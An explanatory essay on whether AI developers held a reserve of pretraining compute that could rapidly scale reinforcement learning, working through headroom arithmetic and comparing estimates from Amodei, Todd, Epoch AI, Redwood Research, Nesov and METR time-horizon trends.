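# Moving pretraining compute to reinforcement learning: how large was the reserve?

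## The argument and the arithmetic behind it

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, gain their abilities in two main stages of training. In pretraining, which has historically been much the larger stage, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. In reinforcement learning (RL), which comes later, the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. In late 2024 and 2025, AI developers had clusters sized for pretraining and used only a small part of that computing power, or compute, for RL. Some observers concluded that developers could scale up RL by orders of magnitude (factors of ten) almost immediately, without waiting for new hardware, and that capabilities would jump as a result.

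### From base model to reasoning model

The models at issue are reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. OpenAI made the term popular with o1-preview in September 2024 but published little about how it trained the model. The Chinese company DeepSeek disclosed far more about its own method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The core of that method starts with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a finished pretrained model, or "base model". Researchers gave it questions in mathematics, coding and logic whose answers a program can check, and the model made 16 complete attempts, or rollouts, at each one. A rule-based checker gave one reward for a correct final answer and another for presenting the reasoning and answer in the required format, but none for the content of the reasoning.

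The algorithm then compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same question. An attempt with reward R gets an "advantage" of

A = (R − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

and training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right, and leave the format reward aside. Each right answer then has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are right, or all 16 wrong, no attempt stands out from the group and the model learns nothing from the question, although the 16 attempts cost as much compute as any others.

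Each training step used 32 questions, so 512 rollouts, and DeepSeek ran 10,400 steps, for a total of about 5.3 million rollouts. On AIME 2024, a difficult American mathematics contest for school students, the average single-try score of this experimental model, R1-Zero, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew much longer, and DeepSeek doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens late in the run, so later steps took more compute than early ones. The R1 that DeepSeek released went through further rounds of RL and of training on selected examples, mostly to make it readable and useful outside mathematics and code.

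### Counting compute

Researchers measure training compute in FLOP, single arithmetic operations. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a public database of AI models, sets out two ways of estimating it in Epoch AI's *Estimation*. One is to count the operations. When a model processes a token, it performs about two operations for each of its parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Learning from that token takes a second pass backwards through the model at about twice the cost. Hence the common rule:

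training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 10 trillion tokens needs about 6e24 FLOP, a 6 followed by 24 zeros.

The other way to estimate training compute is to multiply the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and their utilization. Utilization is the fraction of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. It is typically 30 to 50% in large training runs, because chips spend time waiting for memory and for each other. Epoch AI's worked example is an image model from 2020 that took 2,500 chip-days on V100s. At a peak speed of 125 trillion operations a second per chip and 30% utilization, that comes to 8.1e21 FLOP.

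GPU-time is the number of chips multiplied by the hours they run, regardless of how much arithmetic they do. Comparing two jobs by GPU-time gives the same ratio as comparing them by FLOP if their utilization is the same. RL has lower utilization than pretraining because the model must first generate its attempts token by token, which keeps chips less busy than training does. To convert FLOP into dollars in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assumed 15 to 35% utilization for pretraining and 5 to 20% for RL, with even lower RL figures in their appendix. An RL stage that accounts for 1% of a model's FLOP therefore takes up more than 1% of the GPU-time, which is what the developer pays for.

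RL's share also depends on what is counted. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* describes the convention of counting only the final version of a system, which excludes failed runs and experiments. In a joint essay with writers from Google DeepMind, Epoch AI points out that the usual sum of pretraining and post-training (everything after pretraining, RL included) also omits the compute used to generate synthetic data and to build reward models, the separate models that score attempts no simple rule can check. For Microsoft's phi-4, an extreme case, generating synthetic data took about a quarter of the pretraining budget. A claim that "RL was x% of training compute" therefore describes only the final run, and the effort behind the RL stage was larger.

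### An older idea about idle hardware

The idea that computing power might accumulate before there is a method that can use it is older than language models. It comes from writing on AI takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to something far beyond it. One of the first clear statements is in *Why early singularities are softer* (Sandberg, 2010), a summary of a talk Sandberg gave with Carl Shulman. If hardware is what limits AI, the first human-level system will run on about the largest machine its makers can afford. They will have no spare machines for more copies, and further progress can go only as fast as hardware grows. If software is the limit, because the necessary insights are rare and extra researchers do little to speed them up, hardware will keep improving well beyond what is needed. When somebody finds the missing insight, there will be enough hardware to run many copies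 at once, or bigger and faster ones. Sandberg called this "hardware overhang" and concluded that a late breakthrough would be sharp and an early one gradual.

Nick Bostrom took up the term in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* gives the now-standard definition, a situation in which people can divert large quantities of hardware to running powerful AI as soon as the software exists. But usage never settled. *Taboo "compute overhang"*, a forum post, reported that researchers meant several different things by the phrase and advised them to define it or drop it. The best definition it offered was that an overhang exists to the extent that developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs.

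That candidate is the closest to the RL version, which Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) calls a "compute overhang for RL". (Redwood is a research group working on AI safety.) As in the 2010 argument, a method arrives after the machines that can run it. But these machines were already pretraining AI models, so using the reserve meant giving up or postponing some of that pretraining. The older argument was also about running more copies of a finished system, where twice the hardware gives twice the copies. RL compute goes into making one system better, and how much better is an empirical question. Finally, Sandberg's overhang could grow for decades with no obvious limit, whereas the size of the RL overhang can be calculated from a developer's own budget.

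### The argument in five steps

Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. Developers spent only a small share of their models' training compute on RL.
2. The machines that do pretraining can also do RL.
3. More RL goes on improving models at scales well beyond those that developers had tried.
4. Developers can make the shift quickly, in months rather than the years it takes to build data centers.
5. Therefore capabilities could jump, with no new hardware.

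The first premise was widely accepted in early 2025. According to the joint essay, pretraining had historically taken 90 to 99% of training compute, and RL for o1 likely took less than 10% of what OpenAI had spent on pretraining GPT-4o, the probable base model. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in January 2025 that spending on the RL stage was still "small for all players", in an essay that Epoch AI quotes. Sceptics agreed. Ord, who argues in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that RL turns compute into ability poorly, attributes the big early increases to their "very low base".

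The second premise is true in the weak sense that the same chips can run both pretraining and RL. The argument also requires that a cluster designed for pretraining can run RL without losing most of its speed.

The argument depends most on the third premise. OpenAI's o1 announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs*, reported that performance "consistently improves" with more RL. Its curves were roughly log-linear, so each tenfold increase in compute added about the same number of points. Redwood Research guessed that this would hold for at least another two or three orders of magnitude on tasks such as software engineering. The essay is clear that this was a guess, since nobody outside the companies had good scaling data for RL at that size.

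The argument needs its fourth premise because, on a log-linear curve, a hundredfold increase in compute brings the same two equal steps of improvement whether it takes eight months or a decade. Frontier training compute was growing about fourfold a year, by Epoch AI's estimate, and a hundredfold increase at that rate takes about three years and four months. It takes eight months at tenfold every four months, the pace OpenAI appeared to set between o1 and its successor o3. The "jump" in the conclusion is the gain from fitting that increase into the shorter period. The argument doesn't depend on RL being a better use of compute in general, only on several years' worth of ordinary scaling being available early.

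### What a larger RL stage costs

The cost side needs only one ratio. Let r be the RL share: RL compute divided by the pretraining compute of the same model. If pretraining took P, RL took rP and the total was P(1 + r). Multiply the RL stage by k, leave pretraining alone, and the new total is P(1 + kr). Total training compute has therefore grown by a factor of

(1 + kr) / (1 + r)

If RL uses 1% as much compute as pretraining (r = 1%), a tenfold increase in RL (k = 10) multiplies total training compute by 1.10 / 1.01, or about 1.09, which is a 9% increase. If RL already uses as much compute as pretraining (r = 100%), the same tenfold increase multiplies the total by 11 / 2 = 5.5.

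Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) illustrates this with a model that costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. Tripling post-training adds $4 million, about 2% of the total. Epoch AI judges that, with the new reasoning methods, this improved the model at least as much as tripling pretraining, which would have added $400 million, so developers had good reason to focus on post-training. Epoch AI also warns that tripling post-training would soon be like tripling the entire budget. The cost of tripling does rise as post-training grows, but when the two budgets are equal, tripling post-training only doubles the total. The total comes close to tripling only once RL spending is far larger than pretraining spending.

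The formula so far assumes that somebody pays for the extra compute. The overhang argument is about moving compute that a developer already has. Suppose the base model is finished and the developer, in place of pretraining another one, gives the whole of the next training budget, again P(1 + r), to RL on the existing base. The headroom, meaning the factor by which RL can grow, is then

(1 + r) / r

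which is 101 at a share of 1% and only 2 at parity.

| RL share before the increase | Total training compute after 10 times more RL | Total after 100 times more RL | Headroom if the whole budget goes to RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.09 times | 1.98 times | 101 times |
| 10% | 1.82 times | 10 times | 11 times |
| 100% (parity) | 5.5 times | 50.5 times | 2 times |

The last column overstates the practical headroom because it leaves no compute for pretraining the next base model. If a developer keeps half the budget for pretraining, the headroom halves. RL compute can then grow about 50 times if its current share is 1%, and not at all at parity, where RL already has half the budget.

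Headroom is also very sensitive to r, which depends on whether compute is measured in FLOP or GPU-time. If a model's RL stage used 10% as many FLOP as pretraining, at a third of the chip utilization, the headroom is 11 times in FLOP. But r is 30% in GPU-time, which reduces the headroom to 4.3 times. The GPU-time figure is the actual limit, because the cluster has a fixed number of chip-hours.

RL's share of spending can also rise without any growth in RL. The essay on GPT-5 roughly estimates that the new methods let a developer cut pretraining tenfold and still get the same performance, so $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training could match the $200 million model. Post-training spending is unchanged in that example, but it rises from 1% to 10% of pretraining, and headroom within the model's own budget shrinks from 101 times to 11. Whether the money the developer saved also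 counts as headroom depends on how the ceiling is defined.

### Three different ceilings

People who disagree about how far RL could grow are often measuring against different limits. The formula above uses the model's own training budget as the limit. Two other possible limits are the largest training run to date and all the compute a company has.

Estimates of how much a model's RL can grow can all be correct yet differ widely, depending on the ceiling used. A hypothetical but realistic model from early 2025 might have 2e25 FLOP of pretraining and 1% as much RL, or 2e23 FLOP. If its whole training budget went to RL, RL could grow 101 times. The largest training runs at that date were somewhat above 1e26 FLOP, so RL could grow about 500 times before reaching that size. OpenAI ended 2024 with the equivalent of about 386,000 Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip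 Users explorer* (2026). At 30% utilization, that fleet performs nearly 4e27 FLOP in a year, around 18,000 times the model's RL compute.

The second ceiling is the compute used in the largest training runs. Epoch AI used this ceiling in its forecast for reasoning models, arguing that RL can grow faster than everything else only until it catches up with those runs. The ceiling has been rising, since frontier training compute has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. The record in Epoch AI's summary of its findings is about 5e26 FLOP, for xAI's Grok 4. Most companies don't hold the record, and a company with smaller clusters cannot match it just by reallocating its own compute.

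The third ceiling, a company's whole fleet of chips, is the highest but the hardest to draw on, because the fleet also serves customers and runs experiments. In 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development and $1.8 billion on inference (running finished models), by Epoch AI's estimate. Denain and Wu put the final training runs of its released models at roughly a tenth of the research and development part. In principle, OpenAI could have made its final runs ten times larger without renting another chip. But most of the other nine tenths went on the experiments and data generation that a developer needs to decide what to put in a final run, and a new method like RL needs more of these, at least at first. Physical capacity was not the obstacle to any single run. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*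 that by December 2025 one site could repeat the training of GPT-4 more than 20 times a month.

The rest of the world's chips are a fourth pool. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts OpenAI's share of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025 at only 10 to 15%. But renting more of that compute is ordinary growth, whereas the overhang argument was about what developers could do with the machines they already had.

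Published estimates of headroom need the same care. In May 2025, Redwood Research estimated headroom of around 30 times, starting from o3, which had already used much more RL than o1. The estimate is in GPU-time, and its ceiling is what AI companies could manage with the compute they then had. The 101 times in the table has a different starting point, unit and ceiling, so Redwood's much lower figure is not a more pessimistic estimate of the same quantity.

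## The view that a large reserve was waiting to be used

Dario Amodei made an early case for fast growth in RL in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay defending American export controls on chips. In late January 2025, DeepSeek had just released R1, Nvidia's share price had dropped about 17%, and commentators were asking whether the controls had failed. To defend them, Amodei had to explain how a Chinese company had matched OpenAI's o1 at low cost.

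Amodei's explanation starts from scaling laws, which describe how results improve smoothly with more training compute. In his hypothetical example, a $1 million model solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. Each tenfold increase adds 20 points, but the first costs an extra $9 million and the second an extra $90 million. A method that nobody has scaled up yet is at the cheap end of such a curve. Amodei wrote that RL on chains of thought was still at that stage: "Spending $1M instead of $0.1M is enough to get huge gains." Companies were already working to raise spending to hundreds of millions of dollars and then billions. He called this a "crossover point", when a powerful new method is still so cheap that it can improve quickly.

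Going from $1 million to $1 billion takes three tenfold increases, so on this reasoning several more gains of similar size were achievable. Epoch AI could not tell whether Amodei meant the dollar figures as estimates for particular models, such as o1 or R1, or as a general illustration. He could presumably only guess at what other companies spent.

Amodei also used "crossover point" to describe the state of competition. Because the RL stage was so cheap, any company with a strong base model could for the moment build a good reasoning model. He expected that to end as companies scaled up the RL stage, after which the number of chips would decide who led. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to require millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, so most of the growth he had in mind depended on hardware that companies had yet to install. He said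 that DeepSeek and its American rivals owned many more chips than they had used for their headline models. But those chips were busy with research and sometimes with larger models that weren't ready for release, so he wasn't describing an idle reserve.

### A thousand times, in dollars

Benjamin Todd wrote *Will we have AGI by 2030?* in March 2025 for 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, much of it about AI risk, and revised it in October 2026. He reasoned that RL compute could increase a thousandfold, because DeepSeek had spent only about $1 million worth of compute on R1's RL stage, while OpenAI and its main competitors could afford $1 billion.

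He had several reasons to think such an increase was realistic. The companies had already raised the money, and $1 billion was small compared with the roughly $10 billion that Amodei had projected for pretraining runs a few years ahead. DeepSeek's recipe was close to the simplest possible version of the method, and it worked. Better chips and algorithms would let each dollar buy more effective training, though larger models would use up part of that gain.

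Todd also thought RL largely removed the shortage of training data that threatened pretraining. A developer can have a model attempt 100,000 mathematics problems, keep only the correct solutions and train the next model on them. That model solves harder problems, which yields more data. Todd rated such data above internet text because it includes the whole chain of reasoning and is known to be correct. He overrated it, because the checker usually confirms only the final answer. Models rewarded only for outcomes can reach right answers through flawed logic, as Dylan Patel and AJ Kourabi of the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis pointed out in June 2025.

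A thousandfold increase in spending would require a large amount of chip time. At $2 per chip-hour, which Epoch AI treats as a typical cloud price, $1 billion buys 500 million chip-hours. The largest clusters of early 2025 had around 100,000 H100s by Todd's figure, and one of them would have needed nearly seven months to supply those hours, running nothing else. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 chips and would have needed about fourteen months. OpenAI's entire fleet at the end of 2024 could have supplied them in 54 days if the company had stopped serving customers and running experiments.

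A thousandfold increase would also have exceeded the largest training runs of the time. Epoch AI estimates that R1's RL stage used roughly 6e23 FLOP, so a thousand times more would be 6e26. The largest run as of early 2025 used somewhat more than 1e26, or about 170 times R1's level. The remaining factor of six required larger runs than any developer had yet done. Todd's estimate was sound for what companies could pay for, but the machines they already had could provide only part of the increase.

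Todd expected RL to take compute away from pretraining. He warned that GPT-5 and GPT-6 might arrive late because OpenAI would put compute into RL instead of a bigger base model. He also expected total training spending to keep rising, so the compute for RL would come from both reallocation and growth.

### The cherry and the cake

Dan Roberts, a physicist who had left the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital for OpenAI, spoke on 2 May 2025 at the firm's *AI Ascent 2025*, a gathering of more than 100 founders and researchers in San Francisco. Sequoia Capital's *9 Years to AGI?* (2025) is the recording, and Roger's Note's *九年內實現AGI?* (2025) contains a full Chinese translation of the talk.

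Roberts showed a row of bars for training compute. The bar for GPT-4o was all pretraining, o1 had some RL on top, and o3 had perhaps a little more. Some future model would have a lot of RL, and later RL would dominate completely. He said the bars were schematic but right in direction, and he called the view contrarian. He illustrated it with a slide from about 2019 by Yann LeCun, then a leading AI scientist at Facebook, which showed pretraining as a large cake and RL as the cherry on top. OpenAI wanted to reverse this, perhaps with a cake of the same size but a cherry so big that it crushed the cake.

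If pretraining compute stays the same, none of it moves to RL. The additional compute for RL was to come from new data centers. Roberts summed up OpenAI's plan as raising $500 billion, buying land in Abilene, Texas, filling it with computers, and using the revenue from the resulting models to build more.

Roberts also acknowledged that OpenAI still had to work out what additional RL would achieve. Before it trained GPT-4, the company had accurately predicted the model's final loss (its error in predicting text) from much smaller runs. With RL and longer reasoning, he said, researchers had to throw out what they had and redefine what it meant to scale compute. Part of his job was to develop the science of this new kind of scaling.

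Roberts's forecast extended the published trend in time horizon, with no jump or acceleration for all the RL he had just described. The time horizon is the time a skilled human needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. It then stood at about an hour and was doubling every seven months. Einstein spent eight years on general relativity, which is about 16 doublings away if every hour of the day counts. Sixteen doublings take a little over nine years, which is when Roberts expected a model that could discover general relativity.

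### Why pretraining machines might be free

Neither Amodei nor Todd explained why a company would have machines to spare for RL. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, came closer in a mid-2025 interview that Sequoia Capital published as *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*. He said that a pretraining run takes up a whole data center for months. Because a model's intelligence grows only with the logarithm of compute, a second run in the same data center adds little beyond the gains from better algorithms. For a large improvement, the company has to wait years for a bigger data center, whereas improvements in reasoning took about six months.

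It is easy to infer from McGrew's argument that the old data center should switch to RL, though he didn't say so. Once a developer has pretrained the biggest model its cluster can handle, it gives up little by using the cluster for something else. This is the best reason to think the reserve was real. Further pretraining on the cluster had become much less valuable, even though the cluster was never idle. McGrew did see one continuing need for pretraining. When researchers improve a model's architecture, for instance to handle longer documents, they have to pretrain again from the beginning and then repeat the RL.

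The overhang McGrew described included data and more efficient algorithms as well as compute. His example was tool use. The first version of o1 could not use tools such as web search while it reasoned, but o3 could. OpenAI had wanted this feature while it was training o1, but needed six months to build and release it. The tenfold increase in RL compute therefore does not explain all of the improvement from o1 to o3.

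*Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and Kourabi, 2025) reported in June that laboratories' spending on RL was still "generally small", especially next to pretraining. It reprinted Roberts's bars with the caption "Where the labs want to go". Patel and Kourabi expected many more billions of dollars to go into RL, but warned that it needed quite different infrastructure from pretraining.

Their only indication of scale is that RL would use tens of thousands of GPUs that year. At $2 per GPU-hour, running 20,000 GPUs for a month costs about $29 million. That is 29 times the $1 million Todd started from, and it could grow about 34-fold before reaching $1 billion. A company spending this much had already used about half of the thousandfold increase, measured in tenfold steps.

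Patel and Kourabi also found a reserve that was actually idle, outside the pretraining clusters. Companies have to own enough chips to serve customers at the busiest hour, so many sit unused at other times. At least one laboratory was using these idle chips to generate synthetic training data for RL, effectively for free. This works because the chips that generate attempts don't have to be in the same place as the chips that train the model on them.

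SemiAnalysis later claimed in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that events had confirmed its view. It reported that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and concluded that 18 months of gains came from post-training and more RL compute alone. A fixed base rules out pretraining as the cause, but it doesn't show how much of the gains came from extra RL compute and how much from tool use, better tasks and better algorithms, which also count as post-training.

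### Who claimed what

None of these five accounts contains the whole five-step argument.

| | RL's share was small | Pretraining machines can do RL | Gains continue at much larger scale | The shift takes months | Capabilities jump without new hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Yes | Not addressed | Yes | Yes | No: fast gains, then millions of chips |
| Todd | Yes | Yes, at pretraining's expense | Yes | Implied | No: fast gains while total compute grows |
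| Roberts | Yes | Not addressed | Yes, but not yet predictable | Not addressed | No: new data centers, steady trend |
| Patel and Kourabi | Yes | Partly: RL needs different infrastructure | Yes | Not addressed | Not claimed |
| McGrew | Implied | Implied | Yes, with slowing progress | Yes | No: fast gains, then a slowdown |

People who worked at the laboratories predicted quick progress from a low starting level of spending, and both Amodei and Roberts assumed that an enormous building programme would sustain it. The stronger claim, that existing clusters alone held enough compute for a sudden jump, came mainly from outside observers who combined the insiders' statements. Redwood Research was closer to this claim than any of the five in the table, since its estimate of about 30 times counted only compute that companies already had.

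### Whether the pattern can recur

In his October 2026 revision, Todd wrote that RL had grown from a tiny fraction of training compute in 2024 to a majority, and would now grow only as fast as the total. Another similar surge would need another method that starts small. McGrew thought new techniques usually begin this way: "there's often an overhang of compute, of data, of algorithmic efficiency improvements".

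This reasoning applies to any new method. Researchers first try it at small scale because they don't know whether it will work. If it does, and it runs on the same chips, the developer can move compute to it from every older method at once. Suppose the first successful version costs $1 million. A company that can spend $1 billion on the method can scale it up 1,000 times, and one that can spend $10 billion can scale it up 10,000 times. The reserve is therefore larger for a method that arrives later, when budgets are larger, as in Sandberg's 2010 argument. On a log-linear curve, however, the larger company's extra factor of ten adds only as much improvement as each earlier factor of ten.

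Todd expects at least one new driver of progress by 2030. When a method shows diminishing returns, researchers look for another, and by his count they have found one every year or two. More fundamental advances, such as deep learning, have come about once a decade. The count is a weak basis for predicting new compute overhangs. Besides pretraining, the recent drivers he lists are RL, longer thinking and agents (models that use tools to carry out long tasks). The last two owe much of their success to RL, and the software that turns a model into an agent needs little training compute.

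The most likely candidates are methods that learn from experience. Current models learn poorly from small amounts of data and do not keep updating their parameters as they work. Todd reports that researchers are trying to fix both weaknesses. He also describes a more direct extension of RL, in which a developer gives an agent a real task, such as making a purchase or writing a popular tweet, and reinforces whatever succeeded. This would provide unlimited training data. He adds that real tasks may be unnecessary, because most training can take place in simulated environments. For example, DeepMind's AlphaZero became superhuman at Go in about a day by playing against itself.

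McGrew rejected the idea that another fundamental method was coming. He predicted that people looking back from 2035 would find that transformers (the architecture behind today's language models), scaled-up pretraining and reasoning had been enough, with models learning to handle images and other media along the way. He added, "I kind of hope I'm wrong." If he is right, no new fundamental method will bring another reserve like RL's.

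Another objection is that even if a new method does arrive, learning from experience may need time more than compute. Go has exact rules, and a computer can play millions of games in a day, but an agent that learns to run a business has to wait for the business to succeed or fail. One way Todd says he could be wrong is that AI might need years of real data, gathered through wide deployment, to learn many important tasks. Patel and Kourabi make the same point about laboratory science and manufacturing, where each experiment takes as long as the physical process. Extra chips can't make an experiment finish sooner, and they can run more experiments in parallel only if there is equipment for them. A developer could therefore have a thousand times more compute than such a method uses and still be unable to speed it up much.

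In Todd's account, new methods tend to arrive as older ones run out, so they have mainly kept the trend lines "weirdly steady", and sometimes made them steeper, rather than causing jumps. Jumps could become more important if hardware growth slows. He thinks limits on chip production could hold growth in AI compute to about 50% a year from 2029. At that rate a hundredfold increase takes more than eleven years, compared with just over three at the earlier pace, so a new method with a hundredfold reserve would bring forward far more years of ordinary scaling than RL did. But Todd also expects slower compute growth to slow the discovery of such methods, because researchers need compute for the experiments that lead to them.

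## The view that the reserve was real but soon used up

Josh You, a researcher at Epoch AI, argued in May 2025, a few weeks after OpenAI released o3, that a hundredfold reserve would not last long if RL compute grew tenfold every few months. He agreed that RL had room to grow and that capabilities might improve quickly while it did. But he thought OpenAI and its rivals were unlikely to scale RL by many more orders of magnitude, because it would soon use as much compute as the largest training runs of any kind. After that, RL compute could grow only as fast as those runs, about fourfold a year.

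### How long the gap lasts

Let R be the RL compute of a leading reasoning model and F the compute of the largest training run. If RL gains a orders of magnitude a year and the largest runs gain b, RL catches up after

years = log₁₀(F / R) / (a − b)

OpenAI had not disclosed R for o1, so Josh You used the estimate for DeepSeek-R1, about 6e23 FLOP, as a guide, since the two models had similar benchmark scores. With F at 1e26, the gap is a factor of about 170, or 2.2 orders of magnitude. If RL compute grows tenfold every four months, as it did from o1 to o3, it gains 3 orders of magnitude a year, while the largest runs gain 0.6 by growing fourfold. The gap then shrinks by 2.4 orders a year and closes in about 11 months, which fits Josh You's "perhaps within a year". In that time RL compute grows about 600-fold, which is the original 170-fold gap multiplied by the 3.6-fold growth of the largest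 runs.

At convergence, the time needed for a tenfold increase in RL compute rises from four months to 20. On a log-linear curve, extra RL compute then adds a fifth as much improvement per year as before. Josh You wrote that progress in reasoning models might slow at this point, but that it could stay fast if better data and algorithms have produced most of the gains so far. His growth rate for the ceiling still looks reasonable. In November 2026 he estimated, in an item in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, that compute spending was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, although those figures cover more than training.

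R1 is only a stand-in for o1, and 1e26 is a low figure for the largest runs. In *Slowdown After 2028*, Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on the forum LessWrong, estimated that xAI's Grok 3 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 each used about 3e26 FLOP in pretraining. The table shows how much these choices matter when the growth rates stay the same.

| Starting RL compute | Gap to 1e26 FLOP | Time to close it | Time with a ceiling of 3e26 |
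|---|---|---|---|
| 1e23 FLOP (roughly Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra) | 1,000 times | 15 months | 17 months |
| 6e23 FLOP (R1) | 170 times | 11 months | 14 months |
| 6e24 FLOP (o3, if o1 matched R1) | 17 times | 6 months | 9 months |

A tenfold error in the starting estimate moves the date of convergence by only five months, so Josh You could forecast it without knowing what OpenAI had spent. He thought the gap was probably less than three orders of magnitude, and even a gap of three would close in 15 months.

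The growth rate of RL compute matters far more. Starting from R1, the gap lasts 8 months if RL compute grows tenfold every three months, 15 months if it grows tenfold every five months, and more than five and a half years if it grows tenfold every year. The four-month figure came from a single step, o1 to o3. Josh You argued that developers might not be able to repeat it because they might run short of varied, difficult problems, or need many parallel experiments to find which problems and reward models work. If growth slowed to tenfold a year, the reserve would last much longer, but there would be no jump, because that isn't much faster than the fourfold annual growth of training compute in general.

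### Thirty times more than o3

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research made the 30-fold estimate of the "compute overhang for RL" in the same month. He based it on his guess that o3's RL run had used about as much GPU-time as the pretraining of GPT-4. A 30-fold increase is about 1.5 orders of magnitude. If each model generation uses ten times as much compute as the last, that was enough for one and a half more generations, or a hypothetical "o4.5".

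Nesov estimates that GPT-4's pretraining took about 2e25 FLOP. At 40% utilization, that is around 14 million H100-hours, or $28 million at $2 an hour. Greenblatt's ceiling of 30 times as much is about 420 million hours, or $830 million, and a cluster of 100,000 H100s could supply those hours in just under six months. The cost is close to the $1 billion behind Todd's thousandfold increase. The multiples differ almost entirely because Greenblatt starts from o3, at perhaps $28 million, while Todd starts from R1, at $1 million.

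The starting point also explains much of the difference from Josh You's factor of 170. If o1 used about as much RL compute as R1, then o3 used ten times that, or 6e24 FLOP, and the gap to 1e26 FLOP shrinks to a factor of 17. Greenblatt also counted GPU-time rather than FLOP. If RL gets a third of pretraining's utilization, 6e24 FLOP of RL takes as many chip-hours as 1.8e25 FLOP of pretraining. That is close to the GPT-4 figure, so the two analyses may be consistent about o3.

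On that basis, the gap to 1e26 would be less than sixfold. Greenblatt's estimate of the headroom was larger because he put the ceiling higher, at the equivalent of about 6e26 FLOP of pretraining. Nesov's figures make such a ceiling plausible. He estimated that 100,000 H100s could perform about 3e26 FLOP in three and a half months, or about twice as many with less precise 8-bit arithmetic.

Greenblatt's guess also implies a different source for the reserve. If he was right, RL was no longer small by the time of o3, since it already used as much compute as GPT-4's pretraining. As far as he could tell, hardly any company apart from xAI was serving a model trained with much more compute than GPT-4. A model with a base of that size and as much RL as o3 would have split its compute evenly between the two, leaving a headroom of only 2 within its own training budget. The remaining factor of 15 came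 from the larger clusters that companies had built since GPT-4. Pretraining could have used those clusters too, but bigger pretraining runs such as GPT-4.5 had brought disappointing returns.

Greenblatt gave no date for the end of the overhang. He expected training compute to grow about 3.5-fold a year, with 2.6 times as much spending and 1.35 times as much compute per dollar. If RL kept growing tenfold every four months while available compute grew at that rate, it would close a 30-fold gap about seven months after o3's release in April 2025, in roughly November. He thought the supply of useful environments (tasks together with the software that runs and scores them) was limiting RL for the moment. But companies were adding environments rapidly, and he expected RL to catch up with the available compute "pretty soon".

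He expected log-linear returns to continue for at least two or three orders of magnitude, but the reserve covered only 1.5, so the spare compute would run out before the returns did. He left open whether progress would then slow substantially. He attributed most of the progress of the previous two years to better algorithms, and thought that a new system trained with only GPT-4's compute would not be much worse than o3. If so, slower growth in RL compute would remove only the smaller source of recent progress.

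### A one-time shift in the trend

Nesov applied the same idea to time horizons. The main series of time-horizon measurements comes from METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, an August 2025 post by a METR researcher, put the doubling time at seven months since 2019 but four months since 2024. In a comment on the post, Nesov suggested that the acceleration was plausibly RL catching up with pretraining. He thought RL had almost caught up in Grok 4 and possibly in GPT-5. If the acceleration stopped soon, it would have been "a one-time effect" that moved the longer trend forward by less than a year.

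On a plot of the logarithm of the time horizon against date, steady doubling appears as a straight line, and faster doubling as a steeper one. In Nesov's account, the line first rises at the slope that corresponds to doubling every seven months, steepens while RL catches up, and then returns to its original slope. The final stretch is parallel to the old trend but above it, which means that models keep the lead they gained over that trend but the lead stops growing.

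Suppose the steep stretch lasts T months, with a doubling time of d months. It contains T/d doublings, which would have taken 7T/d months on the old trend. The trend has therefore moved forward by

shift = 7T/d − T = T × (7/d − 1)

With a four-month doubling time, the shift is three quarters of the length of the steep stretch.

| Steep stretch | Doubling time | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (September 2024) to August 2025 | 4 months | 8 months |
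| o1-preview to the end of 2025 | 4 months | just under 12 months |
| All of 2024 and 2025 | 4.3 months | 15 months |
| All of 2024 and 2025 | 4 months | 18 months |
| All of 2024 and 2025 | 3.5 months | 24 months |

Nesov's "less than a year" is right if the steep stretch began with o1-preview and ended by late 2025. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, uses the table's last row and puts the figure at about two years. By that estimate, time horizons at the end of 2025 were about ten times longer than they would have been without the acceleration. The post gives the same explanation as Nesov and also predicts a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once RL takes up a sizable part of compute spending. The table's 4.3 months comes from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which used a revised set of tasks and found a doubling time of 131 days since 2023.

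The main uncertainty is when the faster trend began. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* fits two joined straight lines to the record-setting models and finds the break in February or March 2024, about six months before o1-preview. Several models that did not write out long reasoning were already on the faster trend. Refitting the lines to random subsets of the models moved the median break to late April, and 95% of the breaks still fell before mid-May.

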